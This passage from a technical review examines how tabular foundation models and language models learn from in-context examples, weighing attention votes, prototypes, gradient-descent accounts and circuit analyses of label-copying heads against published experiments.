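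### Exchanging the rules

If the models use different rules, a rule that fits one model should fail on another. Biloš and colleagues tested this by applying each rule to the internal states of all three models.

| Model | Own output | Attention vote | Five nearest neighbours | Prototypes | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 54.7% | 52.3% | 61.7% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
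| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 77.6% |

Prototypes lose 33 points on TabPFNv2, and the vote loses almost 40 on TabICLv2. The choice between them matters less on Mitra, where prototypes lose only 9 points.

The vote that fails on TabICLv2 uses the model's own attention weights. TabICLv2 has no layer with sharp attention, and flattening the attention in any one of its 12 final layers lowers performance by at most a few points. A vote based on a different similarity measure can work well. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaced the last stage of TabICL with an explicit similarity-weighted vote over the support labels and fine-tuned the model, which then performed on a par with existing tabular models on 55 datasets. Because of the fine-tuning, this result isn't evidence about how the original model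 works, but it does show that the architecture doesn't inherently need prototypes.

Prototypes may fail on TabPFNv2 for a reason that has little to do with the model's rule. They are averages of support rows, which contain labels, while query rows contain a dummy value instead. Miftachov and colleagues point out that, in models of this kind, a row's embedding depends on whether it enters as a support or a query row, even if its features are identical. Averages of support embeddings may therefore be poor reference points for query embeddings, even if the query embeddings cluster well among themselves.

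Two of Biloš and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained linear probes on support rows and tested them on query rows. In the first three layers of TabPFNv2, these probes score only about 30%, well below the 50% from always guessing the largest class. A probe that found no class information should score about 50%, but one that learned to read the label from the label cell could easily score lower on query rows, where that cell holds a dummy value.

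The other result comes from choosing the prototype layer separately for each dataset by held-out accuracy. This usually selected one of the earliest layers, and accuracy dropped from 52% to 31%. The drop could occur if held-out accuracy was measured on support rows, whose labels are easiest to read in those layers.

A fairer exchange would pass the support rows through TabPFNv2 a second time, as query rows, and average the resulting representations. Miftachov and colleagues do this in their own model to make support and query embeddings comparable.

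Probe accuracy in TabPFNv2 jumps from 47% to 78% between layers 8 and 9. Biloš and colleagues take this as the point where readable class structure forms, but because of the same mismatch, it may instead be where a query row starts to look like a labelled row. That would still support the weighted-vote account, because copying support labels into the query's label cell should produce that resemblance.

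### Predicted failures

A rule should also let us predict which changes to the data will cause errors. Biloš and colleagues designed two alterations to test this. The first flips the labels of "hubs", the 15% of support rows that are most often among the nearest neighbours of others. This should make a vote less accurate, because these rows count in the votes for many queries. The second replaces each value with its rank within the column. This is meant to keep the order of the values but destroy the distances between them, which prototypes depend on. The table gives the change in accuracy on 24 datasets, in percentage points, for both alterations and, for comparison, a smooth distortion. The last two columns are for an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, both trained from scratch on the altered data.

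| Alteration | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub labels flipped | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −4.8 |
| Values replaced by ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 | −4.3 | −7.6 |
| Cube root of each value | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −4.8 | 0.0 |

Biloš and colleagues stress that the first two alterations hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than the neural network. But XGBoost, which uses neither a vote over rows nor prototypes, loses more than TabPFNv2 or TabICLv2 when hub labels change, and about as much as TabPFNv2 under ranking. The alterations also don't distinguish the two rules, since each hurts TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 by similar amounts. Mitra first converts values to quantiles, which are a kind of rank, so the ranking doesn't hurt it.

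The XGBoost results also cast doubt on the ranking test. A decision tree uses only the order of the values, so the cube root has no effect on it. If ranking also preserved the order, XGBoost would lose nothing, but it loses 7.6 points. One likely reason is that tied values receive different ranks depending on their position in the table, which adds noise to columns with few distinct values. On 16 datasets with categorical columns, where ties are common, the losses are larger, at 17 points for TabPFNv2 and 21 for TabICLv2.

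A more specific test would flip the labels of only the five or six support rows that TabPFNv2 attends to most for a given query. This should change TabPFNv2's answer but leave a prototype model's answer mostly the same, because a few flipped labels hardly move an average over a hundred rows.

### Other studies of TabPFN

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, compared six tabular models, including TabPFNv2 and TabICL, mainly on two-class tasks. They trained their probes on query rows because support rows already contain their labels. They also retrained each model's output layers separately for every depth, and all six models then predicted well from early layers. TabPFNv2 therefore seems to encode much of the answer before layer 9, but in a form that its original output layers cannot yet decode.

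Balef and colleagues' ablations are hard to reconcile with the collapse to 49%. Skipping an early layer did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one did little or none. In TabPFNv2 especially, the layers after the skipped one largely corrected the prediction. Flattened attention may do more harm than a missing layer because it adds a misleading average of all the support rows, while a skipped layer adds nothing. If so, the layer-9 vote would be less essential than the collapse implies. This does not explain why disabling one MLP was so damaging in Biloš and colleagues' experiments.

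Gupta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about when the answer appears in simple regression tasks. They gave TabPFNv2 formulas such as $z = ab + c$ and found that a linear probe could read the answer from layer 5. Applying the model's own output layer to the intermediate states gave the right value only around layers 7 and 8. The product $ab$ was also readable in the middle layers. A vote would not need to compute this product explicitly, but the product could help the model judge which rows are similar. As with any probe, the model may not use what the probe can read.

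Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran causal tests on the newer TabPFN-2.5 by disabling individual heads on two artificial regression tasks. They studied attention across columns, so their results neither confirm nor refute a vote across rows. However, they found two heads in the first layer with equally concentrated attention, and disabling one had a clear effect while disabling the other had almost none. The sharp attention in layer 9 is therefore a good reason to look for a vote there, but it is not evidence that the model depends on one.

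### Similar accuracy and different computations

TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 give the same label on 93% of query rows in the benchmark of Biloš and colleagues. The vote extracted from TabPFNv2 matches TabPFNv2's labels on only 87% of rows and TabICLv2's on 86%. Judged by labels alone, TabICLv2 would be a better surrogate for TabPFNv2 than the extracted vote, and the vote would describe both models about equally well. The evidence that the models compute differently therefore has to come from their internals. The clearest difference is that flattening one layer's attention ruins TabPFNv2 but barely affects TabICLv2.

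The models may make similar predictions because they have similar training goals. They learn from synthetic tasks to approximate the Bayesian prediction for the labels of new rows. If they come close to it, their predictions will be similar, even if one network computes them with a sharp vote over cells and another by gradually sorting rows into clusters.

In either case, most of the work comes before the final rule. In TabICLv2, the accuracy of different rules at different depths shows how the representation develops:

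| Stage in TabICLv2 | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw table | five nearest neighbours | 77.2% |
| Row vectors before the last 12 layers | linear classifier | 81.2% |
| Row vectors before the last 12 layers | prototypes | 73.5% |
| After the last 12 layers | linear classifier | 85.9% |
| After the last 12 layers | prototypes | 85.4% |

Biloš and colleagues emphasise how little the 12 layers add, given that they hold 95% of the weights. The gain is under 5 points for a linear classifier but 12 points for prototypes, so the layers mostly take classes that were already separable and form them into clusters that averages can describe. They do this collectively, since flattening the attention in all 12 reduces accuracy to 57%, though no single layer matters much.

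Such gradual processing may not need many different layers. Balef and colleagues trained a small tabular model with one layer applied up to six times, and it performed almost identically to a model with six separate layers. A single layer applied once did clearly worse. The gradient-descent constructions also repeat one operation, but many other iterative procedures would produce the same result, and Balef and colleagues did not test which one the layer had learned.

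## Do language models perform gradient descent on their examples?

Unlike the smaller tabular models, language models read their examples as ordinary text and are trained mostly to predict the next word, so findings about the tabular models may not apply to them. Dai and colleagues still applied the gradient-descent account to GPT models in 2022.

Dai and colleagues argued that in-context learning works like fine-tuning, or continuing to train the language model itself on the examples. This claim is stronger than the one based on the regression construction, in which the network trains a small linear model that exists only in its activations. Most tests from 2023 and 2024 concern the stronger claim, and they found little support for it. The weaker claim is much harder to test and remains open for language models.

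### Attention as a weight update

Dai and colleagues start from linear attention. When a prompt contains labelled examples followed by a query, the head's temporary weights split into two parts:

$$o = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad W_0 = \sum_{j \in \text{query text}} v_j k_j^\top, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_{i \in \text{examples}} v_i k_i^\top$$

Without the examples, the head would apply only $W_0$, so the examples have the same effect as adding $\Delta W$ to $W_0$. A gradient update to a linear layer has the same form, with error signals in place of the values $v_i$, so Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

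The split is correct for linear attention, but it also holds for a head with random weights, so it doesn't show that the values are errors. The values are whatever the pretrained value matrix produces. Dai and colleagues also drop the softmax that GPT models use for this derivation, and they acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex.

The case for gradient descent therefore rested on experiments with two GPT models on six text classification datasets. Dai and colleagues gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned it separately on the same examples, changing only the key and value matrices and taking one step per example in the order of the prompt. They then compared both results with the model's zero-shot behaviour (without any examples).

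| Average over six datasets | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 55% | 54% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 64% | 67% |
| Accuracy with in-context examples | 76% | 76% |
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 86% | 89% |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 |

The high percentages in the fourth row are weak evidence that in-context learning works like fine-tuning, because a method that is usually right will be right on most of the examples that another method corrects. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model with examples in its prompt was right on 92.7% of all test sentences and on 91.8% of those that fine-tuning corrected. In-context learning also improved accuracy about twice as much as fine-tuning did, a large difference for two supposedly equivalent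 procedures.

For the last row, Dai and colleagues measured how the examples changed each attention layer's output at the final token, and how fine-tuning changed it. The two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.186. That is clearly higher than the similarity between random changes and those from in-context learning, which was about zero, but it corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which is close to perpendicular.

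Dai and colleagues also added a running average of recent values to the attention output, by analogy with gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients. In a new model with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They took the gain as further support for their account. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which they note helps language models anyway.

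### Untrained models score about as high

The similarity scores turned out to be less informative than they seemed. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that Dai and colleagues had scaled the attention outputs to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output. This can make unrelated changes look similar. Let $z$ be the zero-shot output, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two random changes, perpendicular to $z$ and to each other, with $\sqrt{3}$ times its length. Both new outputs, $z + r$ and $z + r'$, are twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the differences from the zero-shot output point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$. They share the component $-z$, so their cosine is

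$$\frac{(r - z)^\top (r' - z)}{\lVert r - z\rVert\,\lVert r' - z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert \cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac14$$

Two random changes can therefore score higher than the averages in the table. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on the smaller model without the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also ran the comparison on a network with random weights. Such a network cannot learn in context, so any similarity must come from something other than a learned algorithm. On the five datasets with results for both models, the similarity of attention outputs averaged 0.09 for the trained and untrained models alike. The two procedures being compared send the same texts through the same network, which may be enough to produce a slight overlap.

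The result for attention patterns was less clear. Dai and colleagues had compared the raw attention scores, most of which come from the query text and would be similar in any case. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in those scores. The trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained model 0.15, though the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

The model's structure also gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim. When a model reads a prompt, the examples can affect a layer only through that layer and earlier ones, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning a layer's gradient depends on all the later layers. Deutch and colleagues removed this mismatch with a version of fine-tuning that converts each layer's output directly into a next-word prediction and trains that layer on its own cross-entropy loss. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention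 outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores. These values are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that their method's larger gradients caused the rise.

Their results do not rule out the weaker claim, because attention can take a gradient step on a small internal model without information from later layers.

### Example order

Gradient descent on a whole support set adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argued against both versions of the claim because language models do respond to order. They gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight labelled news headlines in ten different orders and measured how much its next-word probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the headlines in the same ten orders. The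 in-context predictions varied much more than those of the fine-tuned models, including models trained on small batches, where order can matter. Two other language models showed the same pattern.

Deutch and colleagues reply that the conflict disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as in the fine-tuning of Dai and colleagues. Suppose two support examples have the same embedding, of length one, but labels of 1 and 0. Starting from zero, with a step size of 0.5 on squared error, training on the label 1 moves the prediction to 0.5, and training on the label 0 then moves it back to 0.25. In the opposite order, the prediction ends at 0.5. A masked transformer might well process its examples this way. Gan and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis in which adding a mask to the regression construction produces gradient descent on one example at a time. The step size in this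 descent never shrinks, so recent examples keep their influence and the result may not converge to the best solution.

Shen and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out this version. They trained for 200 passes over the eight headlines, measured every 20 passes, and found that sensitivity to order fell as training went on. Dai and colleagues had used a single pass, after which order should matter most.

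Order effects also count against the alternatives, because averaging the examples in each class and taking a similarity-weighted vote both ignore order. But in a real language model, each example's representation depends on its position and the text before it, so any of these rules could become sensitive to order.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten words to which each model assigned the highest probability. On AG News, a dataset of news headlines labeled by topic, in-context learning shared fewer of these words with fine-tuning than it did with in-context learning on the same examples in a different order. This was true whether they fine-tuned the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. But models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths also mostly had little overlap with one another, so low overlap doesn't rule out that in-context learning is some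 form of gradient descent.

The accuracy results are harder to reconcile with fine-tuning. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model reached 42% on AG News and 49% on SST-2, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. In-context learning did better in most settings and improved faster as examples were added. With a single example, at least one version of fine-tuning nearly matched in-context learning on each dataset, but the best version varied by dataset.

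Fine-tuning one value matrix is a poor test of the weaker claim, because it follows the gradient of the language model's loss, whereas the regression construction follows the gradient of a small linear model with its own loss. Shen and colleagues also object that the construction needs key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, which LLaMA does not have. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the vectors and adjusting the matrices to match would fill in most of the zeros without changing the computation.

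These exchanges are now dated, since they involved language models with at most seven billion weights. The exchanges undermined the evidence that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, but did not establish what those models do instead.

### A weight change without a loss

A later theorem makes the idea of a weight change exact, even with softmax attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query without the examples and $a'$ the output with them. The MLP would receive the same signal without the examples if its first matrix changed by

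$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

To check this, multiply $\Delta W$ by $a$. The factor $a^\top a$ cancels the denominator, which leaves $W(a' - a)$, so $(W + \Delta W)a = W a'$. For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a = (1, 0)$ and $a' = (1, 1)$. Then $\Delta W$ has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the lower left corner, and $W + \Delta W$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$.

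The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. It also has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that meets the condition. If a residual connection carries the attention output around the MLP, the block also needs a change in its bias. Dherin and colleagues extend the theorem to stacks of such blocks. In a ten-layer transformer, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

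The theorem holds for any prompt, including one without examples, and for a network with random weights. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces the attention. Because it is so general, it provides little evidence about how language models learn. The model never computes $\Delta W$, which is just another way to write the difference between two attention outputs.

The change also depends on the query, because $a$ and $a'$ do. Each query therefore has its own matrix, whereas a classifier trained on the examples uses the same weights for every query. Because each matrix only has to work for one query, rank one is always enough, however many examples the prompt contains. A gradient step that has to work for all queries can need a higher rank, up to nine for a linear classifier with ten classes.

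Dherin and colleagues add the prompt's tokens one at a time and write each resulting weight change as a gradient step. They construct the loss for each step, a linear function of the weights, from the weight change itself. They point out that any sequence of weight changes can take this form.

A model with a single weight shows why this isn't enough. The model predicts $wx$, with $w$ starting at 0, and its only example has $x = 1$ and label 1. The squared-error loss, $\tfrac12(1 - w)^2$, is 0.5. Suppose the prompt has the same effect as changing $w$ to −1. The loss on the example rises to 2, so the model does worse at the task. But the change is exactly one gradient descent step, with step size 1, on the loss $L(w) = w$. Calling the change gradient descent is informative only if the loss measures errors on the examples and we specify that loss before looking at the change.

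Dherin and colleagues recover an ordinary gradient step on squared error when they use linear attention and choose the weights, in line with the regression construction. In a transformer trained on regression tasks, the weight changes closely aligned with those from fine-tuning the MLP. This is evidence of gradient descent in the network they tested, but language models have a different training objective.

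They also looked for a single weight change that would work for many queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, they fitted one matrix to the separate weight changes for up to 100 queries. The more queries they used, the better the matrix reproduced the outputs for new ones. Repeating this with a language model and labelled text would be a useful test. If one fixed change reproduced the model's answers to new queries, the examples would have acted much like training data for a single classifier.

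### Nearest neighbours or logistic regression

Another approach is to give the same examples to a language model and to simple classifiers, and see which classifier agrees with the model more often. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B on six text classification datasets. For each query, it retrieved the most similar texts from the training set and put them in the prompt. It compared the model's label with those of a nearest-neighbour vote and of logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy.

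They conclude that language models behave slightly more like nearest neighbours. On AG News, with ten examples, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the vote was 0.87, measured by Cohen's kappa, against 0.84 for logistic regression. Averages over all six datasets are less consistent:

| Average agreement (kappa) with | GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples | GPT-4o-mini, 20 examples | Llama, 10 examples | Llama, 20 examples |
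|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Each dataset contributes only 50 queries to these figures, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini's higher agreement with the vote also depends on one dataset of offensive prompts, where most examples have the same label. Without that dataset, its agreement with logistic regression is higher.

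The design is unlikely to give a clear answer because the two methods use different features. The vote is a simple majority among the retrieved examples, so all its information about similarity comes from the retrieval step, which uses a neural text embedding. Logistic regression receives the same examples as weighted word counts, a much cruder representation. Any difference in agreement may therefore come from the features rather than the rule.

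A single gradient step from neutral weights is itself a vote, so even a clear result in favor of the vote would not be evidence against such a step. The comparison is really between a vote and a fully trained classifier.

Narnoli and Surdeanu's results show how much language models rely on what they already know. On SST-2 with ten examples, the two classifiers reached 72% and 73%, while the language models reached 90% to 93%. Across the six datasets, GPT-4o-mini agreed more with the vote on datasets where human raters had judged the examples more relevant to the query, with a correlation of 0.73 at ten examples. They suggest that models follow relevant examples and otherwise rely on their training. This is plausible, but a correlation over six datasets is weak evidence, and they note that it does not establish a cause.

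### Sequences from a hidden process

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* tests the question on sequences of symbols that language models can't have memorised. A hidden Markov model generates each sequence. Its unobserved state changes at random, and at each step it produces a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. The language model reads the sequence and predicts the next symbol. This is also a classification task, because each stretch of recent symbols is an example and the symbol after it is the label.

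The study tested 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on 75 such processes. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer. No single algorithm matched the models throughout, but three families of algorithms came close in some settings. Two predict the next symbol from a window of recent symbols, and the third uses the frequencies of short symbol sequences to estimate how the process evolves.

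The study also proves that a transformer can run gradient descent on cross-entropy for this task. The model it trains is a logistic regression on a window of $n$ symbols, fitted to all the windows in the prompt at once. A transformer whose depth grows like $\log n$ can carry out on the order of $\log n$ gradient steps.

With the features used in the theorem, gradient descent can closely resemble copying. Each possible window has its own feature, which is 1 for that window and 0 for all others. The inner product of two windows' feature vectors is therefore 1 if the windows match exactly and 0 otherwise. After one step from zero weights, each symbol's score depends only on how often it followed the current window. Suppose the window "ab" occurs three times earlier in the prompt, followed twice by "c" and once by "d". The first step then favours "c", as would a head that finds matching windows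 and copies what came next. Further small steps bring the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies of two thirds and one third, but "c" remains the most probable symbol.

To find out which algorithm a pretrained model uses, the study trained probes on the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B to read quantities that each algorithm would compute. It then replaced parts of the activations with those from another sequence and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly.

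Information that a probe could read from the activations did not always affect the model's predictions. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, a probe could read the probabilities of the hidden states in the first three layers, but changing the activations there did not change the model's prediction as expected. Predictions based on the most recent symbol alone were also easy to read, but altering them had almost no effect. The same alteration worked well in a process where the latest symbol nearly identified the state. Across both processes, altering the predictions of a linear rule on the last four symbols had the strongest effect on the model's output.

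The study concludes that language models learn approximations that resemble gradient descent on a limited window. The evidence for the limited window is better than the evidence for gradient descent. In these tests, the linear rule's weights came from ridge regression, which computes them with a direct formula. Gradient descent on the same features could produce similar weights, so a match in the final result does not show how the model reached it.

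The intervention is also limited because it altered the rule's predicted score for each possible next symbol. If a model represents its upcoming answer as these scores, changing them will change the answer, whatever algorithm produced them. The intermediate weights of gradient descent would be a more informative target, since they change from step to step in a way that ridge regression does not predict.

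### Tests that would separate the rules

Better tests would change the prompt in ways that affect each rule differently. The table shows what several rules predict if all classes start with equal probability and the embeddings stay fixed. The second column covers both the vote and a single gradient step, which can rank the classes differently only if they measure similarity differently.

| Change to the prompt | Class averages | Vote or one gradient step | Several steps on all examples | One step per example, in order |
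|---|---|---|---|---|
| New order | no effect | no effect | no effect | later examples count more if they resemble earlier ones |
| Second copy of an example | moves the average slightly | counts in full | counts less once the model fits it well | counts less than the first copy |
| One label that contradicts similar examples | normal weight | normal weight | extra weight after the first step | extra weight if it comes late |

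The first row suggests a more precise order test than Shen and colleagues' test. If gradient descent takes one example at a time, swapping two similar examples with different labels should change the answer, but swapping two with perpendicular embeddings should not, because a step on one leaves the prediction for the other unchanged. A general preference for recent text would affect the answer in both cases. Researchers would need to measure similarity inside the model, since the relevant embeddings may differ from those of a separate text encoder.

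Unequal class sizes help distinguish averaging from the other rules, and duplicating a point can distinguish one gradient step from many, as in the earlier example. A language model may also be more likely to output a label merely because the word appears often in the prompt, so each test needs a control in which the examples are unrelated to the query.

Flipping every label is less useful for identifying which rule a model uses. With two balanced classes, rules based on averages, votes or gradient descent from a neutral start would all reverse their predictions. A model whose predictions reverse must be using the labels, but it could be using any of these rules.

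Flipping a single label is more informative, especially if gradient descent starts from the model's zero-shot prediction. Suppose the model already gives a review a 90% chance of being positive. A "positive" label leaves an error of 0.1, while a "negative" label leaves an error of 0.9 and should have nine times the effect, in the opposite direction. In a plain vote, both labels would have the same weight. Narnoli and Surdeanu cite a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones and took this as a sign of learning from errors. But Bayesian inference can predict the same pattern, because unexpected observations also change beliefs more than expected ones.

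Causal interventions could test for these errors. Before a language model reads an example's label, it has already estimated that label's probability by predicting the next word. If later layers compare this estimate with the actual label, raising the estimate should reduce the example's influence on the query. A vote would be unaffected as long as the intervention leaves the example's embedding and label alone. However, the estimate may become accurate only in the later layers, which would leave few layers to use the error. A 2026 circuit analysis used interventions to trace how three language models label sentences, but a test like this one is needed to show whether such a circuit learns from errors or adds up labels.

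## How three language models label sentences from examples

Researchers have studied how language models use examples by changing the models' internal vectors while they read a prompt. This work began with the tokens that hold the labels. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Blocking the label tokens from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, but blocking random other tokens, or blocking the label tokens in the last five layers, had little effect. In later layers, the attention that the final token paid to each label predicted the answer fairly well. Information about each example thus seemed to collect at its label token in the early layers and move to the query in later ones.

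Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, found a similar route in newer models. The model encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, copies this encoding into the label token, and then copies from the labels whose sentences resemble the query sentence. This is the match-and-copy pattern of an induction head, applied to whole sentences. Some information from the examples also reaches the query in other ways. In Llama 3 8B, blocking all attention from the query to the labels lowered four-example accuracy by 10.2 points from 68.6%, while leaving out the examples lowered it by 17.9.

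*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces the route in much more detail in the language models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Most of its prompts use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the models cannot guess the answer from the labels' meanings.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Suppose the prompt labels sentences about animals "foo" and sentences about food "bar", and the query sentence is about a horse. Each line contains a sentence, an arrow and a label, and the model has to continue after the last arrow. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, Gao and Gao describe the following steps:

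1. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty heads attend from each label token back to its sentence and add the sentence's class, animal or food, to the label token.
2. At the last arrow, other heads write the class of the query sentence. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 do much of this work.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads compare the query's class with the classes stored at the labels. They attend most to the labels of animal sentences and copy "foo" to the arrow.
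4. The last layers turn the copied labels into probabilities, while about two dozen heads lower the score of the most recent label.

A separate signal switches the third step on when a label has occurred more than once.

### Paired prompts and nats

Gao and Gao score each prompt by its margin, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the wrong label's, measured in nats. At a margin of zero, the two labels are equally likely, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 2.7.

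Most of their tests use pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place, such as one sentence or one label. They run the model on both prompts and copy an internal vector from one run into the other. If the answer moves towards the other prompt's answer, the vector carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

They also remove heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts. They compare the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers, and they test the chosen heads on new prompts.

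### What a label token stores

If the model searches by class and copies labels, the label tokens' key vectors should encode the class and their value vectors should encode the label.

To test this, Gao and Gao first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which lowered Qwen's margin for the original answer by 7.18 nats. Copying only the values used by the eight most selective readers lowered it by 2.16 nats, while copying their keys raised it by 0.56. Gao and Gao then kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. In this test, copying the eight readers' keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, and copying their values raised it by 0.10. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class raised the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the readers use the sentence's class and not its details.

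The separation is clear in these eight heads, but they account for only 30% of the label effect and about a fifth of the sentence effect. The values across layers 21 to 29 account for 86% of the label effect. For the sentence effect, the paper's main text attributes 2.35 of the 2.87 nats to the keys in those layers, but its appendix lists the same figure for keys and values together.

The heads that write the class are harder to isolate. The top twenty together account for 64% to 92% of the effect, but none accounts for more than 5%, and removing six of them had no more effect than removing six random heads.

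### Matching, copying and holding back

In the constructions of the earlier sections, the query and key matrices copy the same embedding, so the head compares vectors of the same kind. In Qwen, by contrast, the vector that represents the query's class at the arrow is almost perpendicular to the one that represents the class at the labels (cosine 0.07), and the readers' query and key matrices align the two. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, had already compared these matrices to two "towers" that jointly learn a similarity measure.

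The table shows how removing whole groups of heads changes the margin on prompts with twelve examples.

| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 opposing heads | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

Removing the readers from Qwen roughly halves the odds of the correct label, and removing the opposing heads quadruples those odds. These effects are large compared with the average margin, which was only 0.68 nats on one set of twelve-example prompts.

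The opposing heads correct a bias in the readers, which give more attention to recent labels. Without them, the model's predictions tend toward whichever label came last. Cho and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because sentences at nearby positions have more similar encodings, which makes the last examples look more similar to the query than they should.

No single reader matters much, since removing one worsens performance by at most 0.09 nats. Yu and Ananiadou reported a more concentrated mechanism in Llama-7B and GPT-J, where removing 12 heads lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. But six of those heads promote "foo" and six promote "bar", and the 24.4% counts the effect of removing each group only on prompts where the label it promotes is correct. Without the six "foo" heads, Llama-7B answered "bar" nearly every time, so it got almost every "foo" prompt wrong and 99% of "bar"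 prompts right.

Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers to each one's limited output. No head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a large margin needs many heads. Their own test suggests that some readers also carry information that others lack. After removing 17 of the twenty readers, they amplified the remaining three fourfold, which recovered only a small part of the loss on prompts with symbol labels and about half on those with rare words.

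### A formula for the readers' attention

Gao and Gao derive the readers' attention on the matching labels from the softmax. Suppose the prompt has $n$ examples, of which $n_c$ belong to the query's class. Give each non-matching label a weight of 1 and each matching label a weight of $w$. All other tokens together have a weight of $r$. They include the first token of the prompt, where heads often put attention that they do not use elsewhere, and which researchers therefore call an attention sink. The share of attention on matching labels is then

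$$\frac{w\,n_c}{w\,n_c + (n - n_c) + r}$$

This has the same form as the HyperTransformer's class average, where the placeholders received the remaining attention. Each head has two constants to fit, $w$ and $r$.

Suppose $w = 5$ and $r = 2$. With two classes of six examples each, the matching labels get $30/38$, or 79%, of the attention. With six classes of two examples each, they get $10/22$, or 45%. In the most selective heads, Gao and Gao measured 60% to 80% with two classes and about 45% with six.

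They fitted the constants on twelve-example prompts with two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This test is easy to pass, because two constants have to match only four class counts, and the formula can easily come within 0.1 for a head that hardly attends to labels. A better test is to use the same constants to predict the share on new prompts. With one example per class, the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

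The prediction failed with eighteen examples. The median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set, and the formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads. For a less selective head with $w = 2$ and $r = 48$, for example, the formula predicts that six matching labels out of twelve get 18% of the attention and nine out of eighteen get 24%. One Qwen head gave 18% to six matching labels but only 19% to nine.

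The prediction may have failed partly because it kept $r$ fixed, when $r$ should grow with the number of words in the prompt. This cannot fully explain the failure, because the sink is a single token at either prompt length and its share did not shrink. Its score must have risen relative to the labels' scores, and Gao and Gao cannot yet say why.

### A switch that responds to repetition

The attention sink also lets the model avoid copying. Qwen gives the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Accuracy can be below 50% because the model may continue with any word, not just a label. The model still correctly retrieves a label that occurs once if other labels in the prompt repeat, so it responds to the prompt as a whole.

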